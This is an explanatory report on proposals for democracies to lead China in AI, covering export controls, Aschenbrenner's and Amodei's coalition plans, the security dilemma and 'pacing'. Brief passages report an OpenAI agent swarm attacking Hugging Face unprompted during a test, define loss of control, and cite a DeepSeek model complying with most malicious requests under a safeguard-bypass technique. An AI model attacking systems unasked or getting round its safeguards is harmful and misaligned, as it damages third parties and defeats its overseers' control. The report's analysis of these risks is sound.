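# Strategies for a democratic lead in AI, and whether announcing them provokes a race

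## What a decisive AI lead is and how announcing one could provoke a rival

Since 2024, some AI company leaders, researchers and United States officials have argued that democracies should build a clear lead over China in advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and use it to shape the world order. Critics reply that announcing this aim pushes China to speed up and makes agreements on AI safety harder to reach. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down so that safety work could keep up. He also asked Washington to withhold advanced chips from China, which he expected to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years" (quoted in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*). By 14 September, China's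 commerce ministry had called the essay further proof that the United States is pursuing technological hegemony, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest that the gap between it and people might be as large as the gap between people and frogs or fieldmice. Nobody knows when either will arrive. In a 2023 survey they cite, 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI could outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates have since moved earlier, and a few researchers hold that AGI already exists.

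Compute means the chips and data centres that train and run AI systems. Export controls are legal limits on selling advanced chips, and the equipment that makes them, to named countries. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, described access to chips and chip-making tools as the most important factor within American control that could let China close the gap.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. Advocates of a democratic lead do not always say they want that much. In its May 2026 policy paper *2028*, Anthropic set a goal of being 12 to 24 months ahead of China, and objected to the word "race" because it implies a finish line after which one side has won for good. But the paper also described a self-reinforcing lead that would attract allies, talent and markets until Beijing had to bargain from weakness.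 Officials in Beijing would have to guess how large that lead would become.

### From a lead in AI to dominance

The argument that an AI lead could become general dominance starts with AI that speeds up AI research. That process could end in recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines as AI that designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it had not reached this point and that it is not inevitable, though its staff already delegate a growing share of AI development to its models.

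The loop matters for a rivalry between countries because it can turn a short lead in time into a large lead in capability. Suppose one country is six months ahead. If AI capability, on some measure, doubles every two years, the leader's systems are about 1.2 times as capable as the follower's. If the loop shortens the doubling time to two months, the same six-month lead makes them eight times as capable, even though the follower has not slowed down. A laboratory with more chips can also run more experiments and so find better algorithms sooner, which adds to the lead. Rendall and colleagues note that AI might also improve the design and manufacture of chips, which would extend the loop beyond software.

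The leader would then have to turn better models into power. Cyber operations are the quickest way to do this. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model the company gave to selected partners in April 2026, can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human guidance, and Anthropic asks its readers to imagine that a Chinese laboratory had built it first. Anthropic also expects a government to field a new capability in autonomous targeting or the control of drone swarms within weeks of a model acquiring it. In industry, AI could shorten research cycles in semiconductors, biotechnology and materials. The most extreme possibility is that an adversary could no longer retaliate with nuclear weapons. Some of the analysts whom Rendall and colleagues survey fear that AI could cause this by locating the adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by running a missile defence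 that stops every missile.

Sceptics dispute different parts of this chain. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. Others point out that brilliant designs still have to go through procurement and production. That objection is strong for missile defence, which has to be built, but weak for cyber operations, where the product is software. A third group expects espionage to erase any lead quickly. Anthropic, which advocates a lead, provides some evidence for this view when it says that Chinese laboratories stay close partly through distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginal advantage on a frontier model becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances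 also count. He also asks why the United States would still control an AI strong enough to outweigh all of those factors. Researchers call that outcome loss of control, meaning that AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can correct them.

The danger of provocation remains despite these doubts, because a government responds to what it believes about a rival's prospects. Rendall and colleagues argue that even an unjustified fear of a disarming first strike could make a state quick to use its nuclear weapons in a crisis.

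### The size of the American lead in 2026

Estimates of the current capability gap vary more than the confident claims on either side suggest. Epoch AI, a research institute that scores models on a combination of many benchmarks, found that every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The newest leading model in that comparison dates from December 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, were four months behind the best closed ones. That comparison is between types of release, not countries, but Chinese companies make many of the strongest open models, so China's lag may be shorter than seven months.

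Stanford University's annual AI Index reported in April that the performance gap had "effectively closed", with the top American model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March, according to Business Today (2026). This conflicts less than it seems to with the four-month lag on Epoch AI's index, because a few per cent on a benchmark scale can correspond to months of work. The four-month lag amounted to eight points, only about 5 per cent of the score of a leading model such as GPT-5.2. The value of a few months' lead depends on how fast the field is moving.

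Chinese developers have remained competitive since then. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) found that it beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, but beat the stronger Claude Fable 5 on only 12. A company's own choice of tests tends to favour its model, so the second result is more informative. In September, *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cited Fortune's reporting that American companies remained months ahead in performance, but that some Chinese models could handle about 75 per cent of the engineering tasks on one tracking platform at around a fifth of the cost.

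The gap in compute is far wider. Kumari cites a White House figure that the United States has 74 per cent of the world's total. In May, Anthropic used the two chipmakers' published plans to estimate that Huawei, Nvidia's biggest Chinese competitor, would produce 4 per cent of Nvidia's aggregate computing performance in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic lobbies for tighter controls and benefits from them commercially. Production figures also understate the compute Chinese laboratories can use, because some smuggle American chips or rent them in Southeast Asian data centres. Even with generous allowances for both, the gap remains large.

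Anthropic's goal of a 12-to-24-month lead is roughly two to three times the average lag that Epoch AI measured. For the strategy to succeed, China would have to fall further behind during the years that Amodei regards as the most important geopolitically.

### How the security dilemma would work

In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe, so they respond in kind. An American official's declaration that democracies must lead in AI, or a tighter US chip rule, could start one even if the motive is wholly defensive. Anthropic, for example, says it wants this lead to deter aggression and prevent automated repression.

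The rival then has to infer the motive behind the statement. Officials in Beijing know that Americans want to be far ahead in a technology that Americans themselves say could alter the balance of power. A country that wanted the lead for protection would give much the same speeches and impose much the same controls as one that wanted it for domination, so a cautious planner will prepare for the worse case. AI makes the motive harder to infer than older weapons did because, as Rendall and colleagues observe, analysts cannot count it like planes or missiles and often misjudge what it can do.

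A rival might respond by spending more on AI, weakening safety checks, becoming more secretive or refusing to negotiate. In the extreme, it could take preventive action, meaning sabotage or an attack to stop the United States from gaining a decisive advantage. Americans then see the response as proof that they were right to worry, and their next statement is harsher.

The reaction to Amodei's essay shows the second step and little of the third. The commerce ministry drew a conclusion about the intentions of the United States from what Stan describes as a chief executive's personal blog post. But two of the Chinese experts whom Global Times interviewed attributed the essay to business interests, an explanation that gives readers much less reason to fear the Pentagon. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said Amodei wanted to protect his company from Chinese open models, and Liu Shaoshan of the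 Shenzhen Institute of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics for Society said that talk of national survival raises an AI company's valuation.

The dilemma also requires a rival that has not already committed to racing. If China's leaders would rather hold back together with the United States than race, the two countries are in an assurance game, in which each will race only if it expects the other to. If China's leaders are already racing as hard as they can, no speech can make them go faster. Rendall and colleagues see no clear sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. Anthropic considers the Chinese Communist Party highly motivated to lead, and points to the tens of billions of dollars that Beijing has put into AI and semiconductors. Much of the disagreement about rhetoric is a disagreement about which of these descriptions of China is correct.

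### Two separate claims

Critics of race rhetoric, meaning public statements that present AI as a contest one country must win, make two claims that they often conflate. One, the acceleration claim, is that announcing a bid for dominance makes rivals speed up their own programmes. Rendall and colleagues write that China may not be racing now but "may feel compelled to do so" if the American race narrative takes hold.

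The foreclosure claim is that announcing a bid for a decisive AI lead makes cooperation on AI risk less likely. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer, argues that the race narrative distorts the debate on AI governance in both the United States and China and undermines international cooperation. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to a Singapore newspaper, Falcucci argues that China is unlikely to negotiate after Amodei called it a grave danger. He also suggests that harsh words could make it harder for the democracies that use them to cooperate, and mentions a study in which hostile descriptions of an adversary raised public resistance to working with it against a common threat.

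Either claim could be true without the other. Two governments can build as fast as they are able and still sign a limited agreement, and an offended government can walk out of talks without spending any more on AI. Anthropic defends the reverse of the foreclosure claim. It thinks productive engagement is most likely when the United States is far ahead, because a large lead gives Washington leverage. Harsh language might also prevent some kinds of cooperation but not others. According to Kumari, Amodei distinguishes narrow agreements, such as a ban on certain dangerous uses, from a broad limit on the speed of AI development, which would tempt each side to cheat. IFP, an American think tank, recommended in 2026 that Washington use its existing AI dialogue with Beijing to write joint guidelines for automated AI research and prepare ways to verify them.

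### Words, policies and capability

Statements, policies and demonstrated capabilities could each provoke a rival, and they usually arrive together. President Trump has remarked that "whoever wins AI wins", and NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* quotes Amodei's wish for a lead "as large as possible". Export controls restrict China whatever tone accompanies them. Demonstrated capabilities can provoke a rival without any announcement of intent. After the release of Mythos Preview, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst whom Anthropic quotes complained that his country was still sharpening swords while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, noted reports in June 2026 that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations. Chinese intelligence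 officers would probably learn more from that placement than from any essay about AI strategy.

The remedy and its drawbacks depend on what provokes Beijing. If words do, advocates of a lead could moderate them and lose almost nothing. If export controls do, Washington has to weigh the provocation against the compute that the controls deny to China. If the capability itself does, polite language would achieve little while American laboratories kept releasing stronger models.

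The content of the rival's response could help show which of the three provoked it. Chip controls should push China towards making its own chips, and a frightening cyber model should push it towards cyber defence and building a comparable model. Talk of winning a race to superintelligence should, if it matters, produce a state programme aimed at superintelligence. Timing is a second test. Anthropic argues that export controls did not start China's drive for chip independence, since Beijing launched its main semiconductor programmes years before the controls. The timing does show that the controls did not begin the drive, but they may still have enlarged it.

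Cases in which the three differ are rare but more informative. The Trump administration still talks of winning but allows sales of Nvidia's H200, a capable AI chip, to China under certain conditions. NDTV reports that Beijing has avoided the H200 in order to develop its own industry. If current policy alone had driven China's push for self-reliance, a looser policy should have weakened it. But hostile words, a long-standing industrial plan, or fear that Washington could cut off supply again next year would each lead to the same behaviour.

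Official statements are weaker evidence than budgets, procurement records and internal documents. Anthropic suspects that Chinese officials and state media call export controls futile in order to influence American policymakers. Anyone who discounts those statements for that reason should also discount the commerce ministry's complaint about hegemony. Experiments offer the cleanest comparison, because researchers can change only the wording of a rival's announcement and hold policy and capability fixed, but the participants are seldom the people who make such decisions in Beijing. To test the foreclosure claim, researchers would need to examine whether talks open, stall or collapse after a hostile speech, a new control or a striking model release, and what reasons the delegations give in private as well as in public.

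## Proposals for a coalition of democracies to lead in AI, 2024 to 2026

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for a democratic lead in AI in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), as did Dario Amodei in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). Both wanted a coalition of democracies to get well ahead and then offer other states a bargain, but they differed on what China should do in return. Amodei has since reversed his advice on how fast the coalition should move, though he still calls for tighter restrictions on China.

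### Aschenbrenner's "healthy lead"

Aschenbrenner's proposal depends on a short timetable. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, he extrapolated trends in compute, spending and algorithms to predict AGI by about 2027 and vastly superhuman systems about a year later. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, his chapter on geopolitics, he argues that whoever has superintelligence will dominate everyone who lacks it, so the United States and its allies must develop it first.

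Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to illustrate how much a technological lead can matter in war. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technology, in the form of guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and better sensors.

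Aschenbrenner then supposes that billions of automated scientists could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the ordinary pace, a lead of two or three calendar years would equal 20 to 30 years of technology, the margin the coalition had over Iraq in the Gulf War. This conclusion depends on the tenfold figure. If AI merely doubled the pace of military research, a two-year lead would equal about four years. Aschenbrenner concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much practical friction would slow progress, but he argues that the leader would not need miraculous advances and that robots building robot factories would solve much of the production problem.

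He thinks the leader could probably also disable an adversary's nuclear weapons. It could find submarines and mobile launchers, and send millions of mouse-sized drones behind enemy lines to sabotage the weapons before they were fired. If AI goes from human-level to superhuman quickly enough, a lead of a few months might be enough, because the first superintelligent systems could shut down an adversary's forces by hacking alone.

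Aschenbrenner thought the United States could lose its lead to China. In 2024 he judged that Huawei's best AI chip was only two to three times worse than Nvidia's for the money, and that China could make up the difference by spending more. He expected electric power to limit the largest data centres more than chips would, and China had added roughly as much generating capacity in ten years as the United States had in total. He also thought China could steal what it lacked, because American laboratories guarded their algorithms and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so poorly that he expected the key breakthroughs to leak within 12 to 24 months. His immediate recommendations were therefore to tighten security at the laboratories, to build the largest data centres in the United States rather than in dictatorships with cheap money, and to have AI companies work with the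 military and the intelligence agencies.

Aschenbrenner also expected Beijing to "wake up" to AGI and start racing when it saw software engineers automated, AI companies valued at trillions of dollars and enormous data centres going up. On this account, the Chinese leadership would react to capability and money, whatever Americans said about dominance. This is one of the better defences of his own rhetoric, though he did not offer it as one.

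He would offer China and other adversaries a deal only once it is clear that the United States will win decisively. Washington would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and in exchange they would accept safety norms and a non-proliferation regime. He thinks an earlier treaty on AI safety is fanciful because, if a few months' lead can bring total dominance, a government could gain it by secretly running a crash programme. He contrasts this with the nuclear arms control of the 1980s, when each superpower kept thousands of warheads and so could not gain much by cheating. He regards the nuclear non-proliferation bargain, which rested on American military power, as the only precedent that has worked.

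For this to happen, rivals must not attack during the years in which they are losing. Aschenbrenner recognizes this danger, and his offer is meant partly to prevent last-ditch sabotage. He writes in a footnote that there will be a big incentive to disable the enemy's superintelligence data centres before one side pulls irreversibly ahead. But he would make the offer only once the outcome is clear, and the incentive to strike is strongest before then.

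Washington has not tried most of these proposals. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked the predictions in Aschenbrenner's essay up to May 2026 and found that most of the technical ones he examined had come true or were on course. But the political recommendations had fared much worse, since no coordinated coalition of democracies had formed, the leading laboratories had not merged into a single project, and export controls had loosened.

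### Amodei's entente of democracies

Amodei devoted most of *Machines of Loving Grace* to what AI could do for medicine, prosperity and peace, and proposed his "entente strategy" as the way to keep those benefits from autocrats. A coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in AI by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly and denying rivals chips and chip-making equipment. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, an article in the Journal of Political Risk, quotes his description of how the coalition would use that lead. Military superiority built on AI would be the stick, and the carrot would be a share in the benefits of powerful AI, offered to more and more countries in return for supporting the coalition's "strategy to promote democracy". Amodei compared this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. As the coalition grew,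 its worst adversaries would be isolated and would eventually do better to accept the bargain than to keep competing.

Amodei's 2024 terms are much harder for Beijing to accept than Aschenbrenner's. Aschenbrenner would promise a defeated China that nobody would interfere in its internal affairs, so a Chinese leader could accept his terms and stay in power. Amodei asks countries to support the spread of democracy, and the journal article describes him as wanting to use AI against censorship in autocracies to help democratise them. It is difficult to see how the Communist Party could accept those terms without putting its own rule at risk, whatever share of the medicines and economic growth it was offered.

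The physicist Max Tegmark soon rejected the idea in *The AGI Entente Delusion* as contrary to America's own security interests. He also reported that some people in these circles privately called the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China".

In January 2025 Amodei concentrated on the part of the strategy that the United States could carry out alone. With Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, he wrote *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025), a Wall Street Journal opinion piece urging the incoming administration to secure "a historic advantage" for the free world through faster development and strong export controls. Later that month the Chinese company DeepSeek nearly matched the best American models at lower cost, and many commentators concluded that the controls had failed. Amodei replied that they had become even more important. He said they were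 not a way to avoid competition, since companies in democracies would still have to build better models.

### How the proposal changed during 2026

Amodei published his next long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, on 26 January 2026. He asks the reader to imagine that a country of 50 million geniuses appears around 2027, each more capable than any Nobel laureate and able to take ten actions for every one a human takes. He says a national security adviser would worry about several things, including mass unemployment and terrorists using the geniuses' skills. The two dangers that matter most for a democratic lead are that the country might have hostile aims of its own, and that a dictator or a company might use it to seize power.

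The danger from AI systems themselves is a reason for their builders to go slowly, while the danger that a dictator gets them first is a reason to hurry. Amodei thought AI might be able to build better AI without people in only a year or two, but he still wanted limited rules and asked governments to keep their interventions as targeted as possible. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought Amodei's remedies were more worth reading than his warnings.

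The January essay still proposed the entente. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a hostile article in the magazine Current Affairs, quotes Amodei describing China as autocratic and as operating "a high-tech surveillance state", and criticises him for dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies.

A May 2026 paper by Anthropic, which expects transformative AI by 2028, describes two versions of that year. In the one the company prefers, the United States leads China by 12 to 24 months, so any striking new capability that an American laboratory releases in 2028 reaches China only in 2029 or 2030. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and cheap data centres from Huawei and Alibaba run a growing part of the economy in poorer countries. Anthropic argues that Washington could get the first outcome by stopping chip smuggling and the rental of restricted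 chips in foreign data centres, punishing distillation, and promoting exports of American AI. It includes exports because it does not think better models are enough. A government that adopted slightly weaker AI faster, across its economy and security services, could still come out ahead.

Anthropic offers Beijing much less than Amodei's original strategy did in 2024. It supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, and it offers American allies better technology and a larger market. Amodei's strategy included a package of benefits that China could earn by giving up the contest, but Anthropic does not describe one.

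Amodei brought the carrot back in June, in a form meant chiefly for members. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, gives the fullest account of how the coalition would work. Its members would:

- share chips and chip-making equipment freely with one another, and work together to deny them to adversaries;
- run compatible safety tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks;
- spread the economic benefits, for example by harmonising drug approvals;
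- defend one another with AI, through cyber defences, drones, classified computing power and shared intelligence;
- cooperate on unemployment and other economic shocks from AI;
- refuse to use AI for mass repression.

Amodei argues for this effort because he expects AI to give a large advantage. A nation with 100 million virtual geniuses could assign 10 million each to military strategy, drone manufacture, intelligence, and other tasks. He compares a country with such AI facing one three years behind to World War II Marines facing medieval swordsmen.

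Ideologically close democracies would join first. Countries that are "less naturally aligned" could follow if they met the standards, and ideally the whole world would eventually belong. Each state would keep full authority over its own affairs. These terms are softer than those of 2024, because a government would no longer have to support a strategy to promote democracy. It would only have to meet the coalition's standards and give up AI-powered repression. The change may make little practical difference for China. Anthropic says that Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition, biometric data and communications surveillance systematically in Xinjiang, so Beijing would have to dismantle an existing system. If some regimes never join, Amodei wants the coalition to be strong enough to "contain and outcompete" them.

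### How slowing down fits with restricting China

By September Amodei no longer wanted the coalition to scale as fast as it could, for two reasons he gives in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, since roughly the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, during a test in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He says less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

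He calls his remedy pacing. Companies would still train models. They would take more time to make them safe, and outsiders would check that they had. He proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of independent evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that the team can verify safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
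2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government help.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, so far as that is possible and anyone can verify compliance.

He says that the steps need not happen strictly in order.

Restrictions on China make the second step acceptable to someone who still wants a lead, because the gap closes if American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not. The Indian Express, in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, reported Amodei's condition that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. The measures he supports to prevent this include curbs on chips and equipment, stronger protection against model theft and action against unauthorised distillation. Stan adds a crackdown on smuggling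 and on remote access to data centres outside China. The controls would replace a treaty that depended on trust, since they would hold China back without its consent while democratic companies used the time.

Whether the proposals' calculations hold depends on how much of China's progress comes from following American companies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese laboratories to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream. They distil American models, copy methods that American laboratories have already proved, and buy training data months later at a fraction of the price. Top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as China's, and IFP estimated that, going by past trends, this alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. It also estimated that distillation wins back about six and a half of those months for China, which leaves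 a gap close to the seven months that Epoch AI measured.

Even if Washington ended distillation completely, the lead would be about 13 months, near the bottom of Anthropic's 12-to-24-month goal. Amodei hopes that pacing will add a year or two before models become critically dangerous. If Chinese laboratories kept going at their own speed during that time, a one-year delay would shrink a 13-month lead to one month, and a two-year delay would put China about 11 months ahead. With today's seven-month lead, a one-year delay would put China ahead.

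ChinaTalk argues that Chinese laboratories would slow down too if American companies delayed their releases. If following American releases is worth six months to Chinese laboratories, and American companies hold new models back for six extra months of testing, the Chinese laboratories also lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the true gap would probably stay about the same. Limits on computing power would reduce the American lead more, though less than one might expect, because each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last. On IFP's figures, a 16-fold compute advantage, or four doublings, is worth 13 months, so American companies that gave up half their compute would lose a little over three months of lead. ChinaTalk concludes that compute limits would take away a chunk of the United States' lead but leave it ahead.

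All this holds only if the restrictions work, and they may be weakest in programming, where they matter most. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from customers, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. It also expects attackers to find ways around them. Hiding the reasoning helps least with programming, because developers can still see which files a model edits and which tests it runs, and a rival can train on those actions. Programming also lets AI help to build its successor, one of the two developments that made Amodei want to slow down.

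Amodei needs China's agreement only for the last step of his plan. He could still pace the American industry if Beijing refused to talk, so the critics' foreclosure claim is less damaging to his plan than it first seems. Their acceleration claim is more serious, because every month by which Chinese laboratories speed up, for whatever reason, leaves American ones a month less to spend on safety. ChinaTalk's estimate treats China's effort as fixed apart from what it takes from the United States. If harsher controls and talk of a grave Chinese threat led Beijing to spend much more on its own research, the pause would have to be shorter.

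### Why the proponents want a lead

The strongest worry behind these proposals is that AI could make dictatorship permanent. Anthropic argues that the need for human enforcers has always limited authoritarian rule. Aschenbrenner describes how AI would remove that limit. Robotic police and soldiers would obey one leader, surveillance would assess every citizen for dissent, and there would be no more risk of coups or popular rebellions. He says he does not know what the right values are, and that he prefers democracy because it lets people discover and correct mistakes. Even someone who thinks the danger of AI is exaggerated can see the force of this argument, since a tyranny that nobody can overthrow would be much worse than losing a few years of economic growth.

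But the same argument applies to democracies once they hold such power. Current Affairs objects that Amodei refines this power and hands it to the American military under a president the magazine considers an unhinged imperialist. Amodei takes the general risk seriously. In June he proposed that Congress and the courts be able to restrain autonomous weapons, perhaps with a judicial "off switch". He also proposed banning the government from using fully autonomous weapons at home and from buying Americans' personal data in bulk, and wrote that AI companies could seize power themselves. If the United States gained a decisive lead before adopting such safeguards, Americans and foreigners would have to rely on its leaders' restraint.

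Proponents also expect a lead to produce better agreements. Aschenbrenner thinks that rivals who know they cannot win will negotiate, and Anthropic calls a lead a prerequisite for favourable terms. This is somewhat plausible, since a government seldom gives up a weapon that it expects to win with. But the weaker party also has to believe that the stronger one will keep its word when nothing forces it to. Aschenbrenner promises non-interference, yet he also writes that people with superintelligence will find it difficult to resist the "terrible temptation" to crush opposition. He does not explain why a rival should expect Washington to resist it. Amodei's gradual coalition is a little more reassuring, because members receive chips and medicines along the way and can see whether the coalition delivers before they depend on it completely. It offers less reassurance to a state that stays outside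 until the coalition is overwhelmingly powerful.

For people who fear loss of control, the most important reason to want a lead is that it gives the leader time to work on safety. At a critical moment, the leader could "cash in" part of its lead, as Aschenbrenner puts it, by stopping for six months to check that its systems were trustworthy, or by moving a large share of its compute from making models stronger to making them safe. A leader two years ahead who stopped for six months would still be 18 months ahead. A leader only two months ahead could not stop at all, and he expects it would race through the most dangerous period. The actual average lead of seven months would leave one month after such a stop. This is why advocates who worry about safety can also want a bigger lead and regard a neck-and-neck race as the worst outcome.

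Anthropic adds that in a close race, companies would rush products out before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It also argues that the leader's habits matter, and cites evidence about China's. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. In American government tests, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests under a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These figures support the view that Chinese models are easier to misuse. They are weaker evidence on whether Chinese laboratories would lose control of their systems, and the clearest warnings about loss of control in 2026 came at American companies.

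Those incidents also count against the idea that a lead produces caution. The United States was months ahead of China when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but American companies were racing one another, and a lead over China does not remove that pressure. Amodei accepts this, since he blames commercial incentives for a race to the bottom and makes agreement among democratic companies a separate step. If no agreement with China is available, a lead may be necessary for a safe slowdown, but somebody still has to make the companies use it to slow down.

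The time gained by a lead must also be useful. Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because nobody could have said what to do with it. In his view, models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says researchers can learn a lot from current models about what goes wrong and how to prevent it. This is a reason for using a lead now, but also a reason to doubt that the years of fastest scaling improved safety as much as the advocates of a lead hoped.

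### Which steps need a public announcement

Critics object to announcing a bid for dominance, so it matters how much of each plan requires such an announcement.

| Step | Who proposes it | Does it have to be public? |
|---|---|---|
| Protect algorithms and model weights from theft | Aschenbrenner, Amodei | No. Companies and intelligence agencies can do it quietly. |
| Detect and block distillation | Anthropic, Amodei | Mostly no. New penalties would need public legislation. |
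| Build more data centres and train stronger models | Aschenbrenner; Amodei in 2024 | No statement of aims, though rivals can see the construction and the models. |
| Develop military and cyber uses | Aschenbrenner, Amodei | No, except that a capability deters only rivals who know about it. |
| Restrict chips and equipment | Amodei, Anthropic | Yes. Exporters and allies need published rules. |
| Recruit a coalition | Amodei | Yes. Countries have to know the terms of membership. |
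| Offer rivals a bargain | Aschenbrenner; Amodei in 2024 | No. Diplomats can make the first offer in private. |
| Admit outside evaluators and limit the pace | Amodei | Yes. Nobody can rely on a secret commitment. |

Governments and companies can take even the public steps without announcing a wish for dominance. The Commerce Department could justify a chip rule by pointing to weapons or cyberattacks. Companies can also act on their own. In September 2025, according to Chhabra, Anthropic became the only frontier company to bar both users in restricted regions such as China and companies anywhere with a majority owner based there. It had to tell its customers about the rule, but could do so without saying that democracies should hold a commanding lead.

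The advocates talk about winning because they have to persuade American politicians. Neither Aschenbrenner nor Amodei held public office, so they needed the support of people who did to get export controls, guarded laboratories or a coalition. Chhabra told senators that the Biden administration had not acted decisively or quickly enough to maintain the American lead. Such arguments work by making the stakes sound high, and Chinese officials can read them too. An advocate who argued only that smuggling is illegal and that a particular model is dangerous would alarm Beijing less but might well fail to persuade Congress.

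Amodei's June coalition is harder to pursue quietly than Aschenbrenner's plan. Amodei wants the benefits of membership to be as attractive as possible and "the costs of remaining outside it clear", and this pressure works only if outsiders hear about it. Aschenbrenner's plan does not require approaching Beijing until the contest is nearly over. Until then, its supporters need to argue publicly only at home, to persuade Washington to treat superintelligence as a matter of national security.

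## How winning the AI race became United States policy

The American government had begun to seek a lead in AI before Aschenbrenner and Amodei urged it to. In September 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, President Biden's national security adviser announced that the United States would try to get as far ahead as it could in advanced chips. By July 2025 the White House wanted "global dominance" in AI. But in December 2025 President Trump loosened chip policy, agreeing to let China buy powerful chips that Biden's officials would have denied it.

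### Sullivan's speech and the export controls of 2022

Sullivan said in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022) that Washington had long used a "sliding scale" for export controls, trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. He dropped this approach for foundational technologies such as logic chips, which do calculations, and memory chips, which hold data. He said the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in those technologies. Amodei has since asked for a lead in almost the same words.

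Under a sliding scale, the limit on the speed of chips a rival can buy rises as American chips improve, so the rival stays the same number of generations behind. If the best American chips double in speed with each two-year generation, a rival held two generations back always has chips a quarter as fast as the best. If Washington instead bans sales of anything faster than today's best chip and never raises the limit, in six years the best American chips will be eight times as fast as anything the rival can buy, and the gap will keep growing. A government that wants the largest possible lead would never be satisfied, and a rival cannot tell how far back it is supposed to stay.

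Sullivan wanted this lead for economic and military reasons. He listed AI beside quantum computing, biotechnology and clean energy, and talked about jobs and medicine as well as weapons. He did not mention AGI or call for dominance. In his most aggressive passage, he said that restrictions by the United States and its allies had forced Russia to use dishwasher chips in its military equipment, and that export controls could therefore wear down an adversary's forces over time as well as keep technology from it. A Chinese official reading this had reason to wonder whether Washington would use export controls against China in the same way.

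The new controls came three weeks later. The Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), described rules that blocked several routes to advanced computing at once:

- Exporters needed a licence to sell China the most powerful computing chips, or to supply anything meant for a Chinese supercomputer.
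- They also needed a licence to equip Chinese factories that made advanced chips. For logic chips the line was 16 or 14 nanometres and below (a smaller number means a more advanced chip). If a Chinese company owned the factory, the Bureau would presume that the answer was no.
- Americans needed a licence to help such factories develop or produce chips.
- The rules also covered some products that foreign companies made outside the United States, so that a foreign seller could not simply take the American seller's place.

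Earlier restrictions mostly targeted individual companies. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how these restrictions widened into controls on semiconductors in general.

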